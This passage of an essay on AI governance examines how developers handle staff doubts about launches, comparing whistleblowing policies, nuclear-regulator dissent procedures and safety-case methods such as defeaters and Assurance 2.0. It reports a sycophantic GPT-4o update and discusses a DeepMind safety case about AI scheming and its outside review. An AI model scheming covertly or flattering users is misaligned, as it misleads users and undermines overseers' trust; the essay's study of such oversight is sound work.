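AIWI found no appeals process, and no way for staff who disagree with an outcome to take their concern directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. This is a problem for a process meant to check whether decision-makers had enough information, because the person with doubts may be the only one who knows what the decision-makers overlooked. Staff can go to a government agency, but that is a drastic step for someone who only wants a test result reviewed again.

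AIWI also couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and executives, or whether the experts Compliance consults come from outside the company. If those experts worked on the launch, they would be reviewing their own decision.

The policy also does not commit OpenAI to monitoring how well the system works, or to reporting regularly on its use to the board, staff or public. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether a concern has ever changed a launch.

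AIWI assessed a document and acknowledged that OpenAI may do more in practice. Staff may also judge the company by other evidence, such as its dismissal of three safety-team members around the start of October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports conflicting explanations. The company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, while they denied foul play and said that such abrupt dismissals were chilling the company's open culture.

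### Anthropic's decision owners and reporting policy

OpenAI's policy refers to the right decision-makers without naming them. Anthropic names its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the Responsible Scaling Policy. The two make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment.

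Anthropic's two executives decide whether to approve a Risk Report after a formal round of staff comments. The company's experts draft the report, and Anthropic then asks staff to point out weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The executives receive these comments with the report. Once they have approved it, they must send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust can then question the executives about a dissenting comment, but only after the decision has been made. At least 200 employees see the final report unredacted.

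This lets people raise doubts about catastrophic risks, but gives them limited opportunity to raise doubts about individual launches. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can release new models in between, though it promises a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. An update that made a model flatter its users would probably fall outside the framework, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats.

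Anthropic has a separate policy for people who suspect that the company is breaking its own framework. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (AIWI, 2025) describes the first public version, under which reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. Anthropic released an update to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March. According to Anthropic, the update added reporting channels and a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations. An employee who isn't sure that a rule applies can therefore ask before deciding whether to accuse anyone of breaking it.

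Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version on Anthropic's policy page in early December, sets minimum requirements for how the company handles formal reports:

- Staff can report anonymously or under their own names.
- They can choose who receives the report. The choices must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.
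- Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document both the report and its findings.
- The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate. It must hear promptly about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

These commitments are firmer than OpenAI's for AI safety concerns. They include an investigation, a written record and regular reports to the board, whereas AIWI found no commitment to quarterly reporting in OpenAI's policy. AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system. But like OpenAI, Anthropic sets no deadline in days for dealing with a report, so a concern handled "promptly" could still be resolved after the launch.

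Anthropic's procedure is also narrower. A tester can use it if she suspects the company skipped a required assessment. If the company followed every step and she still thinks the model is dangerous, she has no violation to report, much like a tester at OpenAI under the 2024 policy. Anthropic also gives staff a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting safety improvements, and an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses. A doubt about a model that complies with the rules would presumably go to the forum, and the commitments to investigate and to inform the board don't cover it.

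Someone at OpenAI can bring almost any worry to a fairly informal review, while Anthropic investigates worries that a rule has been broken. Neither company has both OpenAI's broad definition of a concern and Anthropic's duty to record findings and report them to the board.

### What other developers have published

In December 2025, AIWI wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published only fragments of their whistleblowing policies, or nothing at all. A month later, it still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published theirs.

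Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) nevertheless gave Google an average of 4.9, slightly ahead of OpenAI at 4.8 and Anthropic at 4.7. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gave scores as high as 10 on individual criteria. Google scored just 2 for how easily people covered by the policy can find it. The institute relied partly on what companies told it privately. Anthropic, for instance, had no public policy then but described its rules in a survey response, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The scores are from November 2025, before either OpenAI or Anthropic adopted its current policy, so they are a poor guide to how the two compare today.

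### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

A company can also send a project to reviewers without waiting for someone to doubt it. Microsoft requires its teams to notify its Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses". Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines these as scenarios that could have significant impacts on individuals or society, such as those affecting people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. These projects then go through additional governance steps.

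Microsoft's review can lead to a refusal. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* describes it as hands-on project review and consultation, and reports Microsoft's claim that it has declined to build and deploy certain applications. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* uses a broader name for the programme, "Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies", and describes it in the chapter on release decisions. Microsoft gives the example of a team that went through the review while developing a memory feature.

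This arrangement makes it easier for practitioners to speak up. Suppose a developer has a vague doubt about a tool that ranks benefit claims. She only has to point out that the tool affects people's life opportunities, and the team must notify the office. She doesn't have to show that the tool is faulty, or even mention her doubt. It can come up later, in a review that was going to happen anyway.

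But the planned use triggers the review, so a strange new behaviour in a familiar product could escape it. A team preparing something like the GPT-4o update might have seen no new use to report. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions new policies to manage risks in "sensitive human-AI interactions", which suggests that the company is paying more attention to such problems. A company that relies on categories still needs another way to hear about problems they don't cover.

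### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate procedures for staff who disagree with a decision still in preparation and those who disagree with one already made. The NRC prefers to settle disagreements through informal discussion, and its open-door policy gives staff another way to raise them with management. If talking doesn't help, staff can put their objection in writing.

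The non-concurrence process applies during concurrence, when colleagues review and sign off on a document before the agency issues it. An employee who helped write or review the document can refuse to concur and submit the reasons on a form. According to the NRC, the process is meant to ensure that a differing view is "heard, understood, and considered" in the decision. *Fission Stories #194*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that the employee cannot veto the document, but the form triggers a formal written response.

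Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. The definition in NRC (2015) includes disagreement with an established staff view, a management decision, a policy position or an established practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, uses an inspection of the Oconee nuclear plant to show how this differs from the non-concurrence process. An NRC inspector who disagreed with the inspection report but had no part in the inspection could not use the non-concurrence process. That inspector could still file a differing professional opinion, as could someone who had submitted a non-concurrence and was dissatisfied with the response.

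Staff who were involved in a decision can thus object twice, before the agency makes it and again afterwards. This partly fills the gap that AIWI found at OpenAI, where staff with doubts cannot appeal. An AI company could adapt the first procedure by letting any tester on the sign-off list for a launch withhold her signature and state why. The decision owner could still launch the model, but would first have to answer her in writing.

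NRC staff seldom use the second procedure. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year. The agency had decided 24 of them, and one employee had withdrawn theirs. The low number could mean that most disagreements end in conversation, or that people avoid the procedure. The agency's own assessment found that staff knew about the process and that most would be willing to use it. In its *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, the NRC Office of the Inspector General judged non-concurrence a valuable tool that generally worked as intended, with room for improvement.

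People who had filed a differing professional opinion were much less happy. Renee Pedersen, who once managed both programmes, later studied reprisals at the agency. Utility Dive reports that everyone who responded to a 2016 survey of people who had used the differing-opinion programme felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. Few opinions are filed each year, so there can't have been many respondents, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to reply. Their feelings also don't prove that managers punished them. Still, a survey of all staff mostly measures what people expect of a procedure they have never tried, so it can't offset a bad report from those who have. The NRC has since revised its directive on differing professional opinions, partly to address Pedersen's study.

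Slowness has also been a problem. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) urges the agency to handle differing professional opinions faster, to create "off-ramps" that resolve them without escalation, and to match the effort spent on each to its safety importance. The alliance is a think tank that supports nuclear power, so it has an interest in a faster regulator. But people who raise doubts also benefit from a quick answer, especially when the decision they object to is already in force. An AI company that often updates its models would need a much faster process, or it might answer doubts about a version it had already replaced.

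### When the decision owner wants to launch

The obvious objection is that the person weighing the doubt usually has reasons to want the launch. An executive who has promised a release date hears every day from many people about the problems a delay would cause, and may hear about the doubt once, in a summary written by someone else. The best argument for a decision owner is that they can see the whole picture, but this argument is much weaker if most of the detail has been lost by the time the doubt reaches them.

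Defenders can answer that an organisation can make bad decisions visible to other people. Anthropic sends internal feedback to its board, and Microsoft's reviewers belong to a central office. Such arrangements make ignoring a doubt more embarrassing. They are weakest when the board learns of the disagreement only after the launch, or when the reviewers report to the same executive as the product team.

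An answer such as "We considered your concern" takes the decision owner no effort and gives the doubter nothing to respond to. A more useful answer would say who made the decision, what outweighed the doubt and what new observation would reopen the question. OpenAI could have given its testers such an answer without giving them a veto. It would have had to tell them that it was launching the update because users in the trial liked it, and a tester might have pointed out that people tend to like being flattered.

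## The view that every doubt should be answered in the safety case

A decision owner can give a good answer to a tester's doubt in a meeting, but a month later nobody may remember it. People who hold this view therefore want the answer written in the safety case, next to the claim that the tester doubted, so that anyone who reviews the system can check it. They also want the organisation to answer every doubt before it deploys the system.

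### How a safety case is built

The top-level claim of a safety case is what the organisation wants to show, for example that a chatbot update is acceptably safe for public release. The context specifies the version, the users, the tools the model can operate and what counts as harm. The argument divides the top-level claim into smaller claims and gives the reasons why together they establish it. Evidence such as test results supports the smallest claims.

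For the chatbot, the smaller claims might be that the update doesn't help people commit serious crimes, that it responds safely to users in distress, and that it behaves as the developer's published rules describe. Together they establish the top-level claim only if they cover every important way the update could do harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing down assumptions like this one as separate claims, so that reviewers can see where an argument might fail.

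If nobody has thought about flattery, the safety case contains no claim or evidence about it, and no sign that anything is missing. A reader can't tell whether the company ruled out the harm or never thought of it. Flattery is then an unexamined risk, a possible harm that nobody has assessed, and nobody can judge its size from its absence in the safety case. A practitioner's doubt may be the only hint that such a risk exists. If she mentions it over lunch and nobody writes it down, the safety case will still look complete.

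### The case for recording every doubt

Once a doubt is in the safety case as a defeater, the organisation has three options. It can resolve the doubt, either by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system. It can accept the doubt openly, with a named person explaining what risk remains and why it is tolerable. Or it can leave the doubt marked as an unresolved gap in the support for the claim. A company could still launch with a gap, but there would be a record that it knew about the doubt.

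A doubt needs the same reply whether a junior tester or a chief scientist raises it, because it challenges the same claim. The tester doesn't have to prove that the system is faulty, since the organisation is making the claim and has to support it.

Writing down a doubt also makes it available to people who weren't there when it was raised. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) recommends recording doubts to help later developers and assessors. A doubt about one GPT-4o update could have helped the people testing the next one.

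Doubt can change a claim in a safety case, as it did when Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was licensed in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the reactor's software-based protection system originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. Their disagreement led the engineers to review the safety case for the whole plant, without anyone having to show that the software was faulty. The engineers found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because they could claim greater reliability for a simpler hardware backup. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing after licensing supported it.

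An organisation can combine this approach with others. Aurora, for instance, has its grounding policy alongside a safety case.

### Eliminative argumentation

Most safety cases collect reasons to believe that a system is safe. Eliminative argumentation collects reasons to doubt it and tries to remove them one by one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, took the idea from the philosopher Francis Bacon and applied it to software in 2013. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

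- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim. Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason why the conclusion might not follow. Tweety is a bird of a flying species, but is too young to fly.

Their longer example concerns a medical device and the claim that its keypad markings are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. Goodenough and his co-authors raise six doubts. The reviewers may have examined an old design or done a poor review. The logs may be inaccurate, the trials too few, or the users or conditions of use unusual. In the example, engineers eliminate four of these doubts, and Goodenough and his co-authors write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six". It is not a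 fraction, and it doesn't mean that the claim has a 67 per cent chance of being true.

The two remaining doubts, about unusual users and unusual conditions, would also apply to an A/B test of a chatbot. A test that runs for a few days with a small group may reveal little about people who talk to the chatbot every night for months. Under this approach, a good test result counts as evidence only once somebody can say which doubt it removes.

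The count itself is a poor measure of safety. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that resolving a doubt increases confidence, but that the method doesn't define by how much. A team could add ten trivial doubts, resolve them all and move from 4|6 to 14|16 while the two serious ones remained. A more honest team that discovered two new problems would drop to 4|8, although its system was no less safe than before. Goodenough and his co-authors themselves care more about which doubts remain than about the total. They also concede that people can raise doubts for ever, and suggest stopping when no further doubt is credible, which is a matter of judgement.

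### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. It begins with a positive case, in which evidence supports the top-level claim through a series of logically valid steps. Challengers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. Finally, the organisation lists any doubts that remain and decides whether it can tolerate them. Bloomfield and Rushby call the goal indefeasible confidence, which means that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

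Barrett and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that, under this method, a claim is "unsupported" as long as a defeater against it is unresolved, and so is every claim above it, up to the top. One open question about a chatbot's manner therefore leaves the whole safety case incomplete, however many other doubts the team has resolved.

An organisation can accept a minor doubt after assessing the risk, but a significant doubt defeats the safety case. Much therefore depends on who decides which doubts are minor. A decision owner who is keen to launch could label an inconvenient doubt minor, although she would have to do so in writing.

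*Assurance 2.0* (2020) also suggests building a counter-case, a structured argument that the claim is false. This lets a sceptical practitioner combine several concerns rather than raise a single objection. She might argue that the training rewarded agreement, that the tests didn't measure it and that users in the trial liked being agreed with. Each fact is fairly harmless alone, but together they make a good case against the launch.

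Practitioners' judgement matters even when a system has been tested extensively. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that testing alone could never establish the reliability expected of a commercial aircraft, because even 1,000 copies of a system would have to run continuously for well over 100 years. Engineers instead start with some confidence that the system has few or no critical faults, and use tests to increase that confidence. A credible doubt from someone who helped build the system lowers the initial confidence, and so weakens the conclusion that the tests support.

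### From "slightly off" to a defeater

The GPT-4o testers' remark that the model "felt" slightly off doesn't attack any particular claim. Somebody has to work out which claim it threatens. An entry in a safety case might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In conversation, the update follows the Model Spec at least as well as the current model does. |
| Existing evidence | Offline evaluations look good, and users in the A/B test like the update. |
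| Tester's remark | The model feels slightly off. |
| Defeater | The claim may be false despite this evidence, because the model's manner may have changed in a way that the evaluations don't measure and users don't mind. |
| Evidence that would resolve it | A blind comparison of the two models, followed by a test for whatever difference the testers describe. |
| Decision if no such evidence is found | The claim remains unsupported, and the company doesn't release the update to everyone. |

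This is an undercutting defeater because the person raising it accepts the test results but questions what they show. It could become a rebutting defeater if someone found that the update flattered users more than the current model did.

For the blind comparison, investigators could give the testers 20 unlabelled pairs of replies, with one reply from each model in every pair. The testers would choose the reply that seemed off and explain why. If they were only guessing, they would choose the update's reply in 15 or more pairs about 2 per cent of the time, so that result would suggest they had noticed a real difference. Their explanations matter as much as the score. If several testers wrote that the model agreed with everything, a colleague could write prompts in which the user is mistaken, furious or about to do something rash, and count how often each model goes along with the user. The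 company should decide beforehand how large an increase it would tolerate.

If the update does worse, the company has a fault to fix. If it does no worse, and the testers agree that the test captures what bothered them, the team can close the defeater and attach the results. Failing to tell the models apart would be less conclusive, because 20 short exchanges could miss a problem that appears only in long conversations.

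The hardest outcome is that the testers keep choosing the update's replies but nobody can say what is wrong with them. The company could then make a smaller claim, such as that the update is safe enough for volunteers who know it is experimental, with the older model ready to replace it. A decision owner who still wanted a full launch would have to accept the doubt as a remaining risk and explain why the possible harm was tolerable, which is difficult when nobody can describe the behaviour.

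### How a small doubt can outweigh a measured risk

Safety engineers sometimes put a figure on doubt. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails in at most one use in 1,000, and can't say anything more precise. Let *y* be the limit she claims, 0.1 per cent, and *x* her doubt about that claim, 1 per cent. Bishop and his co-authors work out the worst failure rate consistent with her belief:

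1. With probability 1 − *x*, her claim is true. At worst, the system then fails with probability *y*.
2. With probability *x*, her claim is false. At worst, the system then fails every time.
3. The probability that it fails on the next use is therefore at most (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1.

Multiplying this out gives:

**worst case = x + y − xy**

With the expert's figures, this is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1 per cent, which is 11 times the limit she claimed. Almost all of it comes from her doubt. Making the claimed limit ten times stricter, at the same level of confidence, would only reduce the worst case to about 1.01 per cent, whereas halving her doubt would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent. An organisation in this position gains more from investigating the doubt than from improving a score that is already good.

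Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on belief alone. To guarantee a failure rate of one in 1,000, an expert would need 99.91 per cent confidence that the true rate was below one in 10,000. But a record of use without failures lowers the bound quickly, because it rules out the possibility that the system fails every time. If an expert is 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.05 per cent, the bound falls from about 1.05 per cent to 0.057 per cent after only 50 uses without a failure.

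This improvement depends on the trial uses being representative of real ones, and on the people or software checking the results recognising every failure. The second condition is a serious problem for a doubt like the GPT-4o testers'. If the checks don't count flattery as a failure, a model could flatter every user and still pass every one of thousands of tests, and those passes would do nothing to reduce the doubt.

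Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reached a similar conclusion about catastrophic risks. They observe that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

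Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Flawed arguments are not rare, either. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals.

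The bound from Bishop and his co-authors is the same formula with the most pessimistic assumption, that a flawed argument means certain failure. A milder assumption makes doubt matter less. With 1 per cent doubt and a claimed limit of 0.1 per cent, the doubt adds more risk than the claimed limit only if the system would fail more than about 10 per cent of the time when the argument was wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a related point about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a dangerous black hole. Even if the safety assessment were mistaken, the collider would not necessarily be dangerous.

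Ord and colleagues also limit their argument to very low probabilities and very high stakes. If the estimated chance of harm in a safety case is already 10 per cent, a slight chance of a flaw in the case hardly changes the total. A second, independent argument also helps, because it is less likely that both are wrong than that one is. For an AI developer, that would mean asking people who didn't design the original tests to examine the same claim in a different way.

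### Why one person's unease is hard to quantify

The formula is exact, but the expert's doubt, which affects the result most, may be a guess. A doubt of 0.5 per cent gives a worst case of about 0.6 per cent, and a doubt of 5 per cent gives about 5.1 per cent. A tester who feels that a model is slightly off has no way of telling whether her doubt is 0.5 or 5 per cent. Experts find it hard to provide even one or two pairs of a limit and a doubt, according to Bishop and his co-authors, although they are usually thinking about a failure they can define.

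Doubts also add up across an argument. In their 2025 paper, Barrett and his co-authors examined a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to hold, so 95 per cent confidence in its conclusion required 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. A complete safety case has many more parts, though independent arguments for the same claim could make the target easier to reach.

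The same researchers tried replacing human guesses with a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of the language model GPT-4o mini. The panel estimated a 67 per cent chance that developers would have an incentive not to shut a system down, and repeated runs produced similar answers. But consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, and none of the simulated experts had worked with the system in question.

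Practitioners tend to distrust such figures. Barrett and his co-authors cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to the absolute values that Assurance 2.0 produces and recommend using them for comparisons.

The alternative is to record the doubt in words, which is simpler but less precise. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that a qualitative defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. That suits a tester's unease reasonably well, because the organisation needs to find out whether she is right, and a guess of 2 per cent wouldn't help. Rough numbers are more useful for deciding which of 40 doubts to investigate first, but a low number shouldn't be a reason to drop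 a doubt that nobody has examined.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

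Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months. They describe the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026). To avoid groupthink, each reviewer read the case alone and listed concerns before the group discussed it. The group then went through the argument step by step, attaching defeaters (reasons to doubt it).

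The reviewers found some problems in the claim and its context. The safety case covered "internal deployment" but didn't specify whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. It also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident.

The reviewers also gave counterexamples to DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, without anyone needing to hide anything. The reviewers' other main example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, cost more than $460 million,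 well below their own threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case is enough by itself to rebut DeepMind's general claim.

The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. An undercutting defeater would expose the same gap between test performance and real-world ability in the GPT-4o evaluations.

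DeepMind had listed several defeaters (reasons its argument might fail) and stated that its conclusion would still hold in the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. Writing down a doubt is therefore only the first step. An organisation that stops there leaves a visible gap in its safety case, which supporters of this view accept only if a named person takes responsibility for it.

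Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind during the review and relied on published documents, so the company may have had analyses that answered some of their concerns. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a launch or had written it as research, but they judged it by the standards for a launch. One of them, Bloomfield, had helped develop the method they assessed it against. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit, which is partly why they could find so much to criticise.

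Outside reviewers can find gaps by reading an argument, but they are less likely to find what a practitioner notices after weeks with a model. These reviewers had no list of DeepMind testers' unexplained doubts. If developers included such a list in their safety cases, outsiders could check how the developers had handled each doubt.

### Doubts that have no place in the argument

A defeater has to challenge a claim, and a safety case may not contain the relevant one. Many AI developers' safety cases cover only catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues point out that some definitions of catastrophic harm, which start at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, leave out the psychological harm that sycophancy can cause. A tester worried about a flattering chatbot might find no claim in the safety case that covers her concern. The organisation would then need either a broader top-level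 claim or a second safety case.

Feakins and his co-authors propose starting earlier, with a list of hazards. Developers try to remove each hazard, then to reduce its risk, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept what is left. In one of their examples, the risk owner accepts more sycophancy as a side effect of training a model on human preferences. Someone would therefore have to consider sycophancy when choosing the training method, before a tester noticed it in the finished model. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout their development as well as good performance in a final test.

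A checklist can also prompt people to look for missing claims. The checklist in Barrett and his co-authors' 2025 paper covers faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage and cognitive biases. Among other things, developers must ask whether they have looked for evidence against their safety claim, whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, and whether a team member has been challenging the team's arguments. The list is for cyberattack risks, but most of the questions apply more widely. The list has no question that directly covers whether anyone who has used the system has a doubt they can't explain. One would be easy to add, and a tester could answer it without knowing how a safety case is structured.

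*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that the person deciding on a deployment write a statement of what they understand about the system, the safety case and the decision. If they feel uneasy, even vaguely, they must look for a cause, such as an untested assumption or an awkward fact that somebody has played down. If the unease remains after the search, they record it as a defeater, and if it goes away, they record that too.

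The statement includes a register of things the decision-maker doesn't understand. For each entry, they note how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how an evaluation works internally if only its result matters. But if the launch depends on an assumption she only partly understands, she must resolve the problem, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

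The proposal concerns the decision-maker's unease, but extending it to a tester's would be natural, since the paper also suggests asking whether a safety case includes dissenting experts' views or has played them down. A decision owner who had to explain in her own words why the testers were uneasy would find it hard to launch without talking to them.

There is little evidence for the proposal so far. A team of four tried it over 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They couldn't justify deploying the agent as first planned, so they added controls and changed the decision to whether to invest in further work. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't try them out. A doubt could also get lost at any point as it passes from the safety engineers to the head of research, the technology chief and then the chief executive. Barrett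 and colleagues leave open how the chief executive can justify relying on that chain.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and left many hazards open or unclassified. The people responsible for it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. Leaving a gap visible in a safety case doesn't protect anyone if the people who should act on it don't read the document or take it seriously.

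The same could easily happen to practitioners' doubts. A busy team might close a defeater as "discussed with testers, no action needed", and the safety case would then look better than if nobody had raised the doubt. AI-written documents make this worse because, as the August 2026 proposal warns, they can appear coherent even when nobody understands the system. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and his co-authors discuss, thinks safety cases worsen how developers reason, and would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence.

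Feakins and his co-authors reply that collecting evidence is what a good safety case is for, as long as developers don't leave it until the end. This supports the method more than it supports current practice. A company could guard against empty answers without spending much time, by letting the person who raised a doubt comment on how it was closed and having someone outside the project check a sample of closed doubts.

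A second objection concerns bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They may do so in good faith. A developer who expects a model to pass could choose tests it is likely to pass and see no need for others.

Leveson's remedy is to try to show that the system is unsafe, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried to do. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes a similar practice at BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical systems. Its engineers record all their doubts about a system and argue that it is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find problems. This is the company's own account, and an engineer whose bonus depends on the release may still think of doubts that are easy to answer.

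Barrett and his co-authors (2025) therefore recommend that the team itself, colleagues who didn't work on the safety case, and outsiders all challenge it. They compare this to a trial, in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer are each biased but tend to correct one another. They also cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

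One round of criticism of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's work, while OpenAI was releasing a major update to GPT-4o every two or three months. A developer releasing updates that often could keep one safety case up to date and review only what each update changes, but the GPT-4o problem arose from a combination of changes. A tester who talks to the whole model may notice the combined effect before reviewers who examine each change separately, provided the company leaves enough time before the launch to investigate it.

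## The view that practitioners need protection and advice from outside the organisation

A tester has to be willing to speak up to ask for a stop, brief a decision owner or add a defeater to a safety case, and her employer controls what happens next. People who hold this view don't trust the employer with that much control. They want laws that protect the tester's job, and independent advisers who can help her work out whether her doubt is worth pursuing.

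### Why the employer is a poor judge

A company acting in good faith can still underrate a doubt, because it doesn't bear all the harm of a bad launch. In the invented example of 100 launches, a review was worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeded 10 per cent. If users and other outsiders bear four-fifths of the harm, the company's own loss is a fifth as large, so its threshold is five times as high, at 50 per cent. A doubt that raises the chance of a fault to 21 per cent would then justify a review if everyone's losses counted, but not if only the company's did. The gap narrows if lawsuits make the company pay for more of the harm, or if users also lose out from a delay.

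Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar argument in June 2024, in an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They thought special forms of corporate governance could not overcome companies' "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a phrase quoted in an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Employees also have a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after media coverage. Someone with a vague doubt has less reason to take such a risk, because she may turn out to be wrong.

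An employer's promise not to retaliate may be of limited help. AIWI, which Koch co-leads, warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights, and that standard American technology contracts let companies dismiss staff at will. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people may try their employer first, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator.

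### What happens when software engineers object

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. The researchers let people decide for themselves what counted as an ethical concern, then asked what they had done about it and what had made that easier or harder. Respondents had an average of 17 years of coding experience. They had volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. It also predates ChatGPT.

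One engineer's experiences show how much the response to a concern depends on what the organisation wants. When he reported a safety problem in simulations of construction cranes, his colleagues were already nervous after several serious accidents. They investigated enthusiastically and traced the problem to a data entry error. On another project, a client wanted software to round GPS coordinates in a way that would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. He suggested flagging properties near the boundary for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

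Some engineers succeeded by putting their concerns in business terms. A researcher who worried that facial identification would enable surveillance persuaded his managers to switch to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team was too small for the harder task. But not every concern has a convenient business argument. Another interviewee, who proposed making a virtual reality product more inclusive, was told that nobody had asked for it.

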